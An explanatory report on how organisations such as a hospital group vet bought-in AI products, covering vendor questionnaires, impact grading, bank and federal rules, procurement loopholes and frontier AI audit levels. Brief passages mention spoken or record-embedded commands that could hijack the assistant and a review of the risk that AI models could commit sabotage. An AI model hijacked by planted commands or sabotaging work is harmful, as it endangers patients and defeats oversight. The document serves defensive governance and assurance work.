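# Expert-led vetting of third-party AI models and vendors, compared with automated evaluation

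## What does it mean to vet a third-party AI model before using it?

A third-party AI model is one that an organisation uses but did not train. Organisations rent access to such models, download them, or buy software that contains them. Vetting means deciding, before using a model, whether the organisation can rely on it and its supplier. People read documents, question the supplier and watch the product in use, while software can run the model through thousands of test cases and score the answers.

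Companies needed to vet third-party AI before they were in the habit of doing so. MIT Sloan Management Review asked 18 experts whether companies' responsible-AI programmes dealt effectively with tools from outside for *Responsible AI at Risk*, an article from the early days of generative AI in business. Half said they did, though some panellists were describing what companies ought to do. Philip Dawson of Armilla AI said that many companies made no tailored assessment of the AI they bought. Hospitals now have the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), which gives more than a hundred pages to the task. Its contributors come from hospitals and insurers, and from companies that sell to them, such as Philips and Boston Scientific.

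### Developer, vendor and buyer

A hypothetical hospital group wants its doctors to spend less time typing. A small company offers it an AI assistant that listens to a consultation, drafts the clinical note and files the draft in the patient's record, where the doctor corrects and signs it. The assistant writes the draft using a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. The small company pays a much larger company to use the model and did not train it itself.

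The developer is the organisation that trained the model, in this case the large company. The vendor is the organisation that sells or supplies the model or a product containing it, in this case the small one. The buyer is the hospital group. The term "buyer" also covers an organisation that downloads a free model. A company that trains a model and sells it directly is both developer and vendor.

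Laws and policy papers use other names. The EU's AI Act refers to providers and deployers. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software trade association BSA, divides companies into developers, integrators and deployers. Developers know how they built a model but generally not how other companies deploy it. Integrators, who put a model into an application, know what they changed but usually can't see directly how the model was made or how it is later used. Deployers, who correspond to buyers, know the facts of their own use but typically can't see how the model was trained. BSA argues that the law should fit each company's duties to its role, a position that suits its members. Its description is still useful because it shows the buyer's difficulty, which is that no company in the chain sees the whole product.

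A vendor and a buyer may also differ in how much risk they will accept, as *Appendix A* of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns. An error rate that a vendor accepts across all its customers may be far too high for a cancer ward. The buyer cannot pass the consequences back to the vendor. One member of MIT Sloan Management Review's panel pointed out that people harmed by a tool do not care whether the organisation built it or bought it. Bank supervisors take a similar view of banks that rely on outside suppliers.

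### Model and product

People in the AI industry use "model" loosely. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers, and found that definitions of "model" were sparse and often inconsistent. They define a model narrowly, as its trained parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), together with its architecture, which specifies how to compute with them.

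Almost everything else belongs to the product, which Sun and colleagues call the system. This includes the vendor's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), any documents or records the software looks things up in, the settings, and the screens. Filters that block unwanted inputs or outputs usually belong to the product too, though some contain trained models of their own. Vendors sometimes train a small add-on, called an adapter, that adjusts the behaviour of the weights. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model, so a vendor that supplies one has changed the model, regardless of the name it is sold under.

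BSA compares the model to an engine and the product to a car. In the hospital's assistant, the engine is the language model that turns a transcript into prose. The car also includes a speech recogniser (usually a second model), the vendor's instructions on how to lay out a note, a link to the patient's medication list and an editing screen. If the speech recogniser transcribes the doctor's "fifteen" as "fifty", the draft will contain the wrong dose however good the language model is.

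Sun and colleagues warn that a model can pass rigorous safety assessments and still behave differently once a vendor has built it into a product. They cite a Chinese criminal case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court traced the behaviour to components the developers had added around the underlying model. Model cards and system cards, which developers publish to describe a release and its risks, can also cover parts of the product. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, covers product-level safety filters as well as the model. A buyer who relies on such a card has to check that its own product includes the same filters.

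### Four ways to get a model, and what the buyer can inspect

Evaluators classify access to a model as black-box, white-box or grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability only to put questions to the model and observe its outputs, and white-box access as access to its weights, architecture, training data and internal computations. Grey-box access lies in between, but definitions of it differ. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, it means a partial view of the model's internals, such as its intermediate reasoning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to logs, prompts, lookup documents and records of the software's actions, but not to the model's internals. The typical grey-box investigator in that paper is a company that deploys a third-party model. A buyer who is promised "grey-box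 testing" should ask which kind of access it involves.

The simplest way to get a model is through a paid interface. The buyer's software sends text to the developer's computers and receives text back. Developers sell closed-weight models, whose weights they do not release, this way. The buyer can't see inside the model, but a buyer that builds its own tool on the interface writes the instructions, chooses the lookup documents and can keep the logs, so it knows the rest of the system well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes two limits of testing from outside: guardrails around a released model can hide what the model is capable of, and caps on the number of queries can leave evaluators with too few results for statistical significance. The guardrails are less of a problem for a buyer than for a safety researcher, because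 the buyer will use the model with them switched on, but the caps can hinder both.

A buyer can instead download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to copy. The buyer can then run the model on machines it controls, keep the same version for as long as it likes, examine the model's internal computations, and train it further. This is the deepest access an ordinary buyer gets, though it tends to fall short of full white-box access because developers who publish weights often keep the training data private. Using this access also takes skill, and few hospital groups employ anyone who could learn much from a model's weights.

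The hospital group in the example is buying a product that its vendor built on another developer's model. The hospital group sees the screens and the drafts, while the vendor has the instructions and probably the logs, and the developer has the weights. The hospital group therefore knows less than the typical company in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, and it will learn more only by asking. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises buyers to request an "AI bill of materials", a list of the product's AI functions and the models and outside services they depend on, and to find out how the vendor checks its own suppliers.

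AI can also be added to software the buyer already owns. According to the Council, many healthcare organisations that take an inventory discover that AI decision support has been activated in their record systems, or that firmware updates have added AI to their medical devices, without anyone having assessed the risk. The buyer can inspect no more of such a feature than of a purchased product, and has also missed the usual chance to ask questions because nobody negotiated a purchase. The Council recommends assessing these features retrospectively.

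### Two meanings of "pre-deployment"

AI developers and safety researchers generally use "pre-deployment testing" to mean testing done before a developer releases a model to anyone, including tests by government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. For a hospital adopting an AI assistant, deployment starts when its doctors begin using the assistant, and the underlying model may have been on sale for a year by then. NIST uses "deployment" in this second sense, listing its tasks as piloting the system, checking that it works with older systems, complying with regulations, managing organisational change and evaluating user experience.

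The two kinds of testing produce different evidence. Before release, evaluators often look for dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help with cyberattacks. Their findings may reassure the hospital group that the developer was careful, but they do not show whether the model's draft notes leave out allergies. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the leading developers. They deliberately leave aside companies that only deploy or integrate other people's models, and say that high-risk settings also need their own assessments. They add that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the model that company builds on. The hospital group can carry out the later assessment itself, but it has to rely on others for the earlier one.

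### Who sets the questions and who decides

Expert-led vetting is a review in which qualified people gather and weigh evidence about a model and its vendor before the buyer deploys it, then decide whether to approve it. The reviewers include security and privacy staff, lawyers and what NIST calls domain experts, who know the field where the system will operate, such as doctors and nurses for a clinical notes system. They can approve the product, reject it or give conditional approval, which permits use within stated limits and ends if a stated condition is not met. Their evidence may include attestations, which are statements or certificates from the vendor or its auditor that certain controls exist, and reports from outside assessors, who are evaluators or auditors independent of both the vendor and the buyer.

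In automated evaluation, software runs a model on many test cases and scores the outputs without a person judging each one. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. A harness is the software that presents the cases, gives the model any tools it needs and collects its answers. When no simple rule can score an answer, as with a clinical note, a second language model, called a model judge, may score it.

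Both approaches involve people and software. People write every automated test, choose its cases and decide what counts as correct. Expert reviewers also run automated tests, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define the criteria themselves and automate the procedures wherever feasible. Red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model or product misbehave) can be done by hand or with software, as can much of local validation (testing a product with the buyer's own data, users and workflow).

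Expert-led review and automated evaluation differ in who sets the questions and who makes the decision. In an expert-led review, people who know the intended use decide what they need to find out, can revise those questions during the review, and are accountable for the decision. In an automated evaluation, the questions are fixed before the run begins, and whoever set them for a public benchmark probably did not know of the buyer. The evaluation produces a score, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough for the intended use.

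### What the hospital group needs to know

The Health Sector Coordinating Council sets out dozens of topics for a buyer to cover, beginning with whether the job needs AI at all. The table below gives examples of questions these topics raise about the note-drafting assistant. The middle column covers results from testing the language model alone, such as those a developer or public benchmark would supply.

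| Question | Can a test of the model answer it? | Where the rest of the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Do we need AI for this, or would templates or typists do? | No | The group's own costs and workflow |
| Can the model turn an accurate transcript into an accurate note? | Yes, if the test cases resemble real consultations | A check that they do |
| How often will finished drafts omit or invent something? | In part | Tests of the whole product, speech recognition included |
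| Does it work equally well for all our patients, whatever their accent or language? | In part | Local validation |
| Could words spoken in the room, or text in the record, hijack it? | In part | Red teaming of the product and its permissions |
| Where do the recordings go, and may anyone train on them? | No | Contracts and data-flow documents |
| Which model is underneath, and will we hear when it changes? | No | The vendor's disclosures and contract terms |
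| What happens if the vendor fails or the developer withdraws the model? | No | Accounts, supply agreements, an exit plan |
| Will doctors read the drafts before signing them? | No | Observation of doctors at work |

Only one row has a plain yes, and even that one is conditional. Skipping the tests would still be a mistake, because a few hundred scored transcripts can give a fair estimate of how often a model drops an allergy from a transcript, which no contract or interview can establish.

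The last row affects how strict the review has to be. The Council grades AI products from low to critical by the harm a failure could do, and reserves "medium" for those where people "retain full control and review all outputs". The assistant fits that grade as long as doctors check its drafts. If they start signing drafts unread, errors go directly into the record and then affect treatment. The hospital group then needs to give the product a higher grade and a stricter review, even if its test scores haven't changed.

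## What steps does an expert-led review follow?

An expert-led review begins when someone in the organisation asks for an AI product, and it ends with a signed decision and the reasons for it. In between, reviewers work out whether the job needs AI, grade the harm a failure could do, collect evidence from the vendor, test the product and negotiate terms. The Health Sector Coordinating Council divides the work into phases 0 to 6. Phases 0 to 3 run until staff start using the product, and phases 4 to 6 cover monitoring, incidents and retirement.

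The table puts testing ahead of the contract. The Council's phases put most of the testing after it, which can cause trouble for buyers.

| Step | What reviewers start from | What they produce | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify the use | A department's request | Written justification and business case | Nobody seriously considers doing without AI |
| Grade the impact | The planned workflow and data | An impact level with a short reason | The grade assumes checks that staff don't carry out |
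| Collect evidence | A question set matched to the level | Completed assessment, vendor scorecard, list of gaps | The vendor won't answer, or nobody can interpret the answers |
| Test | A test copy of the product | Threat model and test reports | Testing starts after the buyer has signed |
| Negotiate terms | The list of gaps and the test results | Contract and service levels | The buyer accepts the vendor's standard terms |
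| Decide | Everything above | Approval, conditional approval or rejection | The reviewers have no power to refuse |
| Record the reasons | The decision and its conditions | Signed form and inventory entry | Staff extend the product to uses nobody reviewed |

### Justifying the use

The Council supplies a form for Phase 0. The person who wants the product writes down the problem, the intended use, the prohibited uses, the data involved and how people will check the output. The form also has spaces for a measure of the current situation, a target and a date. The hospital group could write that its doctors spend two hours a day typing notes and that it wants to halve this within six months. It could prohibit the assistant from suggesting diagnoses. It must also explain why templates or typists would not be enough, and estimate the full cost of owning the product and the expected return.

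The organisation should complete the form before it signs a contract, starts a pilot, switches on an AI feature in existing software or connects patient data. By the end of Phase 0 it has a written justification, a business case, a list of the people who need a say and a first impact grade.

The Council warns against adopting AI "for innovation's sake". A vague form is a less obvious problem. If it gives the intended use as "support clinical documentation", almost any test result will look acceptable later.

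### Grading the impact

The Council defines four impact levels, and each level adds controls to those of the level below.

| Level | What a failure could do | Role of people | Examples | Added controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing that affects care, safety or significant sums of money | Users easily spot and correct errors | Email autocomplete, meeting scheduling | Basic set: security and privacy review, user training, a plan for human oversight, a plan for downtime |
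| Medium | Harm to individual patients or transactions | People keep full control and review all outputs | Coding assistance, decision support where the clinician decides | Validation plan, monitoring plan, contract terms on updates and incidents |
| High | Harm to several patients, a department or significant finances | AI substantially influences important decisions, with limited human intervention | Automated dosing recommendations, AI-driven triage | Formal evaluation results, bias assessment, tested fallback, full vendor questionnaire |
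| Critical | Serious harm, death or catastrophic loss | AI decides alone or nearly alone | Insulin pumps under AI control, diagnosis without a physician's review | Clinical safety case, confirmed regulatory route, alerts with escalation plans; the buyer also considers independent validation |

The note-drafting assistant is Medium risk as long as doctors check its drafts. The Council's sample policy requires clinicians who use AI to create a medical record to review it for accuracy and completeness and sign it. A buyer must also grade a product by its riskiest part, so the assistant would become High risk if an update let it recommend medication doses.

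Reviewers can also score the product from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions. The hospital group might give the assistant 2 for patient safety, because a missing allergy could injure someone, and 1 each for influence on clinical decisions and autonomy. Data sensitivity would get 3, since the assistant records private consultations. If unequal effects on different groups of patients get 1, the total is 8, the top of the Medium band (5 to 8). A reviewer who suspects the speech recogniser will struggle with some accents might give 2 instead, which would bring the total to 9 and put the product in the High band.

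When the score and the definition give different levels, the Council applies the higher one. A one-point difference in a score guessed before anyone has tried the product on a patient can therefore add a bias assessment and the full vendor questionnaire to the review. The hospital group could reasonably settle on Medium and still do the bias assessment, since accents were the reason for the doubt.

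### Collecting evidence from the vendor

In Phase 1, the reviewers first check the supplier's finances, security certificates and insurance, as they would for any supplier, and then ask about the AI. The Council provides 69 questions and recommends three depths of assessment: essential questions for every AI vendor, an enhanced assessment for Medium and High products, and a comprehensive one for Critical products. The assistant's vendor would receive the enhanced assessment.

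Two pieces of the guide's advice can conflict. The Phase 0 form calls for the full questionnaire for a High rating, but elsewhere the Council advises rural and smaller organisations to focus on the essential questions. When size and impact suggest different sets of questions, impact is the better basis for choosing. A small hospital has fewer reviewers, but a wrong dose in one of its notes is as dangerous as it would be anywhere else.

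Phase 1 ends with a completed assessment, a security report, a scorecard with a risk rating, a list of unmet requirements and a recommendation to approve, approve with conditions or reject. Much of the later work addresses the unmet requirements, each of which needs a contract term, a control inside the hospital or a decision to accept the gap.

Reviewers often don't know how to judge the answers vendors give them. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees involved in buying or governing technology in seven US cities. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for accuracy figures but could not tell whether the figures were good. Another interviewee's team bought a chatbot service without discussing wrong answers with the vendor. Reviewers can avoid some of these problems by deciding, before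 they send a question, which answers they would reject.

### Testing and signing

The Council places contract negotiation in Phase 2 and most hands-on testing in Phase 3. The hospital group therefore signs before it learns how the assistant performs in the group's own consultations. Johnson and colleagues found the same order in the cities, which had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind vendors' paywalls. The cities often did not renegotiate those contracts, and once harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to.

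Buyers can work around this. The Phase 0 form allows a "pilot only" decision, and the Council intends its sample clauses for evaluation agreements as well as full licences. A hospital group that cannot get a trial can write its acceptance tests into the main contract, with a right to terminate if the product fails.

Testing starts with a threat model, which lists the ways someone could attack or misuse the product and the control against each. For assistants that listen to consultations, the Council names leaked conversations and spoken commands meant to hijack the software. Technical staff then install the product away from live records and check its connections and security settings. Clinicians examine its output, including in cases with missing information, and compare its performance with the vendor's claims. If the results are satisfactory, one department can use the product before the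 others do.

Contract negotiators need to know what the assessment and any early tests found. The Council considers standard software licences insufficient for AI, partly because vendors keep updating their models. A buyer in a hurry may sign the vendor's template anyway. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

### Deciding and recording the reasons

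The organisation gives approval in stages. After Phase 0 it decides whether to look for a vendor, after Phase 1 whether to go ahead with a particular vendor, and at the end of Phase 3 whether staff may use the product. The Phase 0 form has five possible outcomes: approve, approve with conditions, pilot only, reject, or defer until more information arrives.

A conditional approval could limit the assistant to two adult outpatient clinics, and to consultations in English until the group has tested other languages. The approval could lapse if monthly checks show that doctors are signing drafts with obvious errors. A condition such as "doctors must remain vigilant" would be useless because nobody could tell whether doctors had met it.

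A review can lead to rejection only if someone has the power to refuse the purchase. One city's IT director turned down a purchase after the vendor called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary", which city policy did not accept as an answer. Johnson and colleagues found that in other cities, the people running AI reviews could not influence the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors did not meet the city's standards.

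A good record lets someone outside the review reconstruct the decision. It contains the approved use, the impact level with a sentence or two of justification, the conditions, and any threats the organisation has chosen to accept. The requester, the person responsible for AI governance, and any clinical owner sign it. Staff enter the product in an inventory. If the hospital group later wants to use the assistant in its emergency department, a reviewer can see that nobody assessed it for that setting, and the Council's sample policy calls for a new evaluation.

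The remaining phases keep the record up to date. In Phase 4, staff track performance and repeat the assessment at set intervals, such as yearly or at contract renewal, and they revisit the impact level if the use has changed. Phase 5 produces incident plans, which staff rehearse with the vendor. Phase 6 covers retirement, including when a developer withdraws the model a vendor's product runs on. Its outputs include a plan for moving the data and a certificate that the vendor has destroyed its copies.

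### How US banks validate models

US banks have had joint guidance on managing model risk since 2011. On 17 April 2026 their regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, a joint document with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Validation under this guidance has three components:

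- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Where theory is of little practical help, they can compare the model with others.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's outputs with what later happened in the real world.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

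A bank that buys a credit-scoring model may never see its code or the data behind it. The agencies hold that the same principles still apply. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and either its own staff or an outside party can validate the model. Outcomes analysis is especially useful here because the bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones without seeing the code. Hospitals could use the same method. The hospital group, for example, can compare the assistant's drafts with the notes its doctors sign, provided the doctors actually correct the drafts.

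Validation generally comes before first use. If the model is needed too urgently for that, the agencies advise explaining its limitations to the people concerned, then restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This resembles a conditional approval.

The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices caused by poor model management. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which can take actions with little supervision. It therefore does not cover a tool that summarises customers' phone calls, which is a bank's nearest equivalent to the note-drafting assistant. The Federal Reserve and its partners leave the controls for such tools to each bank's own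 governance.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, said the agencies would issue a request for information on generative and agentic AI "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request only as something the agencies had planned in April. Unnamed sources in that article said examiners were already questioning banks about their AI vendors and "kill switches". The FDIC has published its own request, but it concerns the agency's examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

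On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with an executive order. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four illustrative tiers. Tier 4, the lowest risk, covers tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances.

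The grade depends on the potential consequences and the system's autonomy, much as it does in the hospital guide. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) relays the OCC's example that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions might pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary from run to run, or whose behaviour shifts with updates and prompts. The hospital's assistant is such a system, so validating it once before first use may not be enough.

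### Rules for US federal agencies

Federal agencies must follow rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) when they buy AI. OMB memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor. Their contracts must also bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires agencies buying language models to include contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

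Both memoranda work mainly through purchasing and contracts. M-25-22 does not apply to common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, so an agency can acquire a good deal of AI that is not subject to the memorandum's rules.

### How purchases escape review

City governments also have a standard process for a full competitive purchase. A panel scores vendors' proposals, watches demonstrations from the leading candidates and chooses a winner, and the city then negotiates a contract. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often acquire AI in other ways. Employees can buy software below a certain price with a government payment card, in some cities without telling anyone. Free and donated tools can fall below the same threshold. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift". A city can also "piggyback" on a contract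 that another government has already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own. Vendors also add AI features to software the city is already paying for.

The price thresholds are a poor way to sort AI purchases by risk, because an AI tool can be risky even when it costs little or nothing. One procurement director explained that the thresholds are meant to sort purchases by risk, on the assumption that expensive projects are the risky ones. But one city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5, and another interviewee recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. A doctor who tries a free note-taking app on a real patient could expose that patient's information in the same way, and no one would learn of it from a purchase order.

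Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal process. Their nineteen interviews can show how purchases escape review, but not how many do. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, which skewed the sample towards large cities, and they finished interviewing in June 2024, when cities were only beginning to write rules for AI. The routes around review are not unique to cities, since hospitals also make small purchases, use free apps and receive software updates.

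Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review separate from purchasing. An employee starts the review by filling in a form or opening a ticket, and it can cover free tools as well as expensive ones. One city built its review into an online purchasing system that staff had used for years, and an employee there was fairly confident of catching any AI that came through it. Another city sends everything involving an outside company, including donations, through a central review.

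Under the Council's guide, events such as a pilot or a new connection to patient data trigger a review, even if the tool is cheap. The guide doesn't cover AI that individual staff use only for personal productivity, which it leaves to acceptable-use policies. The Council's sample policy forbids staff from putting patient data into public AI tools, including note-takers. The Council suggests finding undeclared AI by searching network traffic for connections to known AI services. Hospitals that want to limit such use can also block those services by default.

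## Who should carry out the review?

A buyer can review a product with its own staff, hire an outside assessor, or rely on tests by a government institute. The Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators have a standard called "effective challenge" that helps in comparing these options. It means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get problems fixed. The regulators wrote the standard for banks' statistical models, but it suits a hospital's AI assistant just as well.

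Suppose the assistant records a mother's penicillin allergy as the patient's own. A doctor with expertise would notice the mistake. If she were also independent, she would report it even if the head of her clinic had promised staff the assistant by spring. If she also had standing, the clinic could not start using the assistant until someone had dealt with her report.

Only the hospital group's own people can have the authority to act on a review, because only they decide what the group deploys. Outside assessors often know more about testing, and some can see things inside a developer that no customer can. But neither they nor a government institute can make the group act on their findings.

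### The buyer's own team

The Health Sector Coordinating Council assigns the tasks in a review with a RACI matrix, which lists who does the work (responsible), who answers for it (accountable), who gives advice (consulted) and who is told about it (informed). The table below leaves out the informed group and covers the tasks that matter most to an approval. The business owner makes the case for the product. The CIO heads information technology, and the CISO heads information security.

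| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Gives advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify the use | Business owner | CIO or CISO | Clinical leadership, privacy, security, compliance |
| Grade the impact | Security team, business owner | CISO | Clinical leadership, compliance, privacy |
| Vet the vendor | Security and compliance teams | CISO | Business owner, privacy, clinical leadership, legal |
| Evaluate the model, including bias and transparency | Security team, compliance | CISO, chief compliance officer | Clinical leadership, business owner, data scientists "if available" |
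| Negotiate the contract | Legal team, procurement | General counsel | CISO, compliance, business owner, privacy |
| Validate the product | Business owner, quality or clinical engineering | Business owner | IT, security, clinical leadership, compliance |
| Put it into use | IT team | CIO | Security, business owner, clinical leadership |
| Reassess it yearly or at renewal | Security and compliance teams | CISO, chief compliance officer | Business owner, IT, privacy |

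The matrix has a problem with independence, because the business owner asks for the product, helps to test it and then answers for the test results. Someone who has spent months arguing for an assistant will find it hard to conclude that it isn't good enough. The bank regulators warn about similar conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and the people who validate it. They also say that the quality of a validation depends more on its rigour than on organisational structure, so the hospital group doesn't need a new department. It could make its quality staff, who already share the testing, answerable for the results, and keep the business owner as an adviser.

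Threat modelling raises a similar difficulty. The Council's matrix assigns it to the vendor, which shares accountability with the business owner and IT security. The vendor knows the product best but benefits from a short list of threats. The hospital's security staff should at least add their own threats before accepting the vendor's list.

Another problem is that doctors have too little authority. Clinical leaders advise on most of the tasks in the matrix but aren't accountable for any of them, and they have no advisory role in the yearly reassessment. The assistant could go live even if a chief physician objected at every stage. The Council's sample policy partly corrects this. It requires the information security, IT and compliance departments to approve any AI product, and the relevant department leaders or committees must also approve products used in patient care. A hospital that copied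 the matrix without the policy would not have that clinical veto.

The review also needs someone who does the work in question, and a medical director may not have typed a full day's notes for years. A doctor who runs a busy clinic knows which details colleagues look for in a note and which ones a tired reader will skip. She can also tell whether checking a draft takes less time than writing the note herself. Doctors disagree about what belongs in a good note, so the hospital group should ask several of them, including some who didn't want the assistant.

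Technical expertise is the hardest kind to find. Under the matrix, security and compliance staff evaluate the model, joined by data scientists only if the hospital has any. A security specialist can judge how a vendor encrypts recordings but may not know whether a 4% omission rate is good, or whether 50 test consultations are enough to measure it. The city employees in Johnson and colleagues' study similarly collected accuracy figures they couldn't interpret. A hospital statistician or a university researcher could provide this expertise for a few days. The hospital group should bring that person in before it sends the questions to the vendor.

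Large organisations may also have internal auditors. The bank regulators expect them to check that the validators worked rigorously and followed the organisation's policies, not to repeat the validation.

### Outside assessors working for the buyer

A hospital group that lacks technical staff can pay an outside assessor to examine the assistant. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a framework for reviews by outsiders, to avoid conflicts of interest. It contains a protocol for interviewing the people involved, a matrix for rating the system's maturity, and a template for the final report. The researchers found that few existing resources covered both how an organisation builds and deploys a system and the system's results, and that few offered evidence of working in practice. Their own framework has had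 only early testing.

An assessor needs to look at both process and results. The assistant might draft excellent notes during a two-week trial even though its vendor has no procedure for checking updates, so the assessor also needs to conduct interviews. The trial is still necessary because interviews alone wouldn't show whether the speech recogniser struggles with Glaswegian accents.

Because the hospital group pays, the vendor can't threaten to withhold the fee. But if the business owner hires the assessor, the assessor still works for someone who wants a favourable answer. The person who will sign the decision should choose the assessor and receive the report directly.

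The hospital group can't hand the whole review to an outside assessor, though. The bank regulators advise banks that use outside help to define each party's role, supervise the work and build it into their own risk management. An outside assessor doesn't know how the group's clinics run, and needs its doctors to explain what a harmful omission looks like. The assessor may also need recordings of real consultations. The group can protect these the way companies sometimes protect trade secrets during an audit, by providing monitored computers or having the assessor work on the premises.

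### Outside assessors who examine developers

An assessor working for the hospital group will rarely have inside access to the company that trained the underlying model. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a US advocacy organisation, explains that people with direct, privileged access to a company can assess its systems thoroughly but are also the least independent assessors. In their paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose combining access with independence by letting independent auditors securely see information that developers don't publish.

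An audit's value depends on what the auditors saw and what they had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. The table gives their January 2026 estimates, and they stress that the costs are very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors can examine | What they still take on trust | Rough cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an interface, with some filters switched off; a little internal information | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots |
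| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, past incidents; staff in several departments | That the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Expected in early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, and any decision or process, over several years | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
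| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented an unknown way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, then read the documents the company supplies and interview some key staff. They may find glaring gaps between policy and paperwork, but they can't tell whether staff follow the paperwork.

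At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether they were run as described. They also check that the audited model is the one the company has deployed. This can expose sloppy work or selective reporting of favourable results, though a company determined to hide something could probably still do so. The upper two levels are meant to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, which requires far more assurance than a hospital needs before buying note-taking software.

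The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems less than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as one of the first AAL-1 audits. In that review, METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude models could commit sabotage. In another assessment, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, which a customer reading only the published version could not judge.

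Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess developers, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. They nevertheless judged in December 2025 that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, had not yet begun. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer, and the specialised organisations and government institutes together employed perhaps a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

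Others describe the same shortage. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls work on AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the argument for turning it into a profession. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, also says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. It sees outside assessment as most valuable in cases such as when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, when a developer tries a new kind of safeguard, or when the subject is classified or highly specialised. This approach makes sense if the aim is to use scarce experts on the most dangerous models, but it leaves much to the developer's discretion and doesn't help a hospital whose vendor uses an older or smaller model.

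Even a thorough audit may cover the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer runs many models at once, and that auditors can correctly approve the flagship while a riskier system goes unexamined. The vendor of the hospital's assistant might be using a cheaper model from the same developer, with different safeguards. The vendor has also connected its model to patient records, a setup the auditors never saw. The hospital group therefore still has to examine the finished product.

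The amount of outside evaluation also varies by developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators, and Google DeepMind uses them but discloses less. Brundage and colleagues describe Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent, and they knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release. A buyer that downloads an open-weight model is therefore less likely to find an independent report on it.

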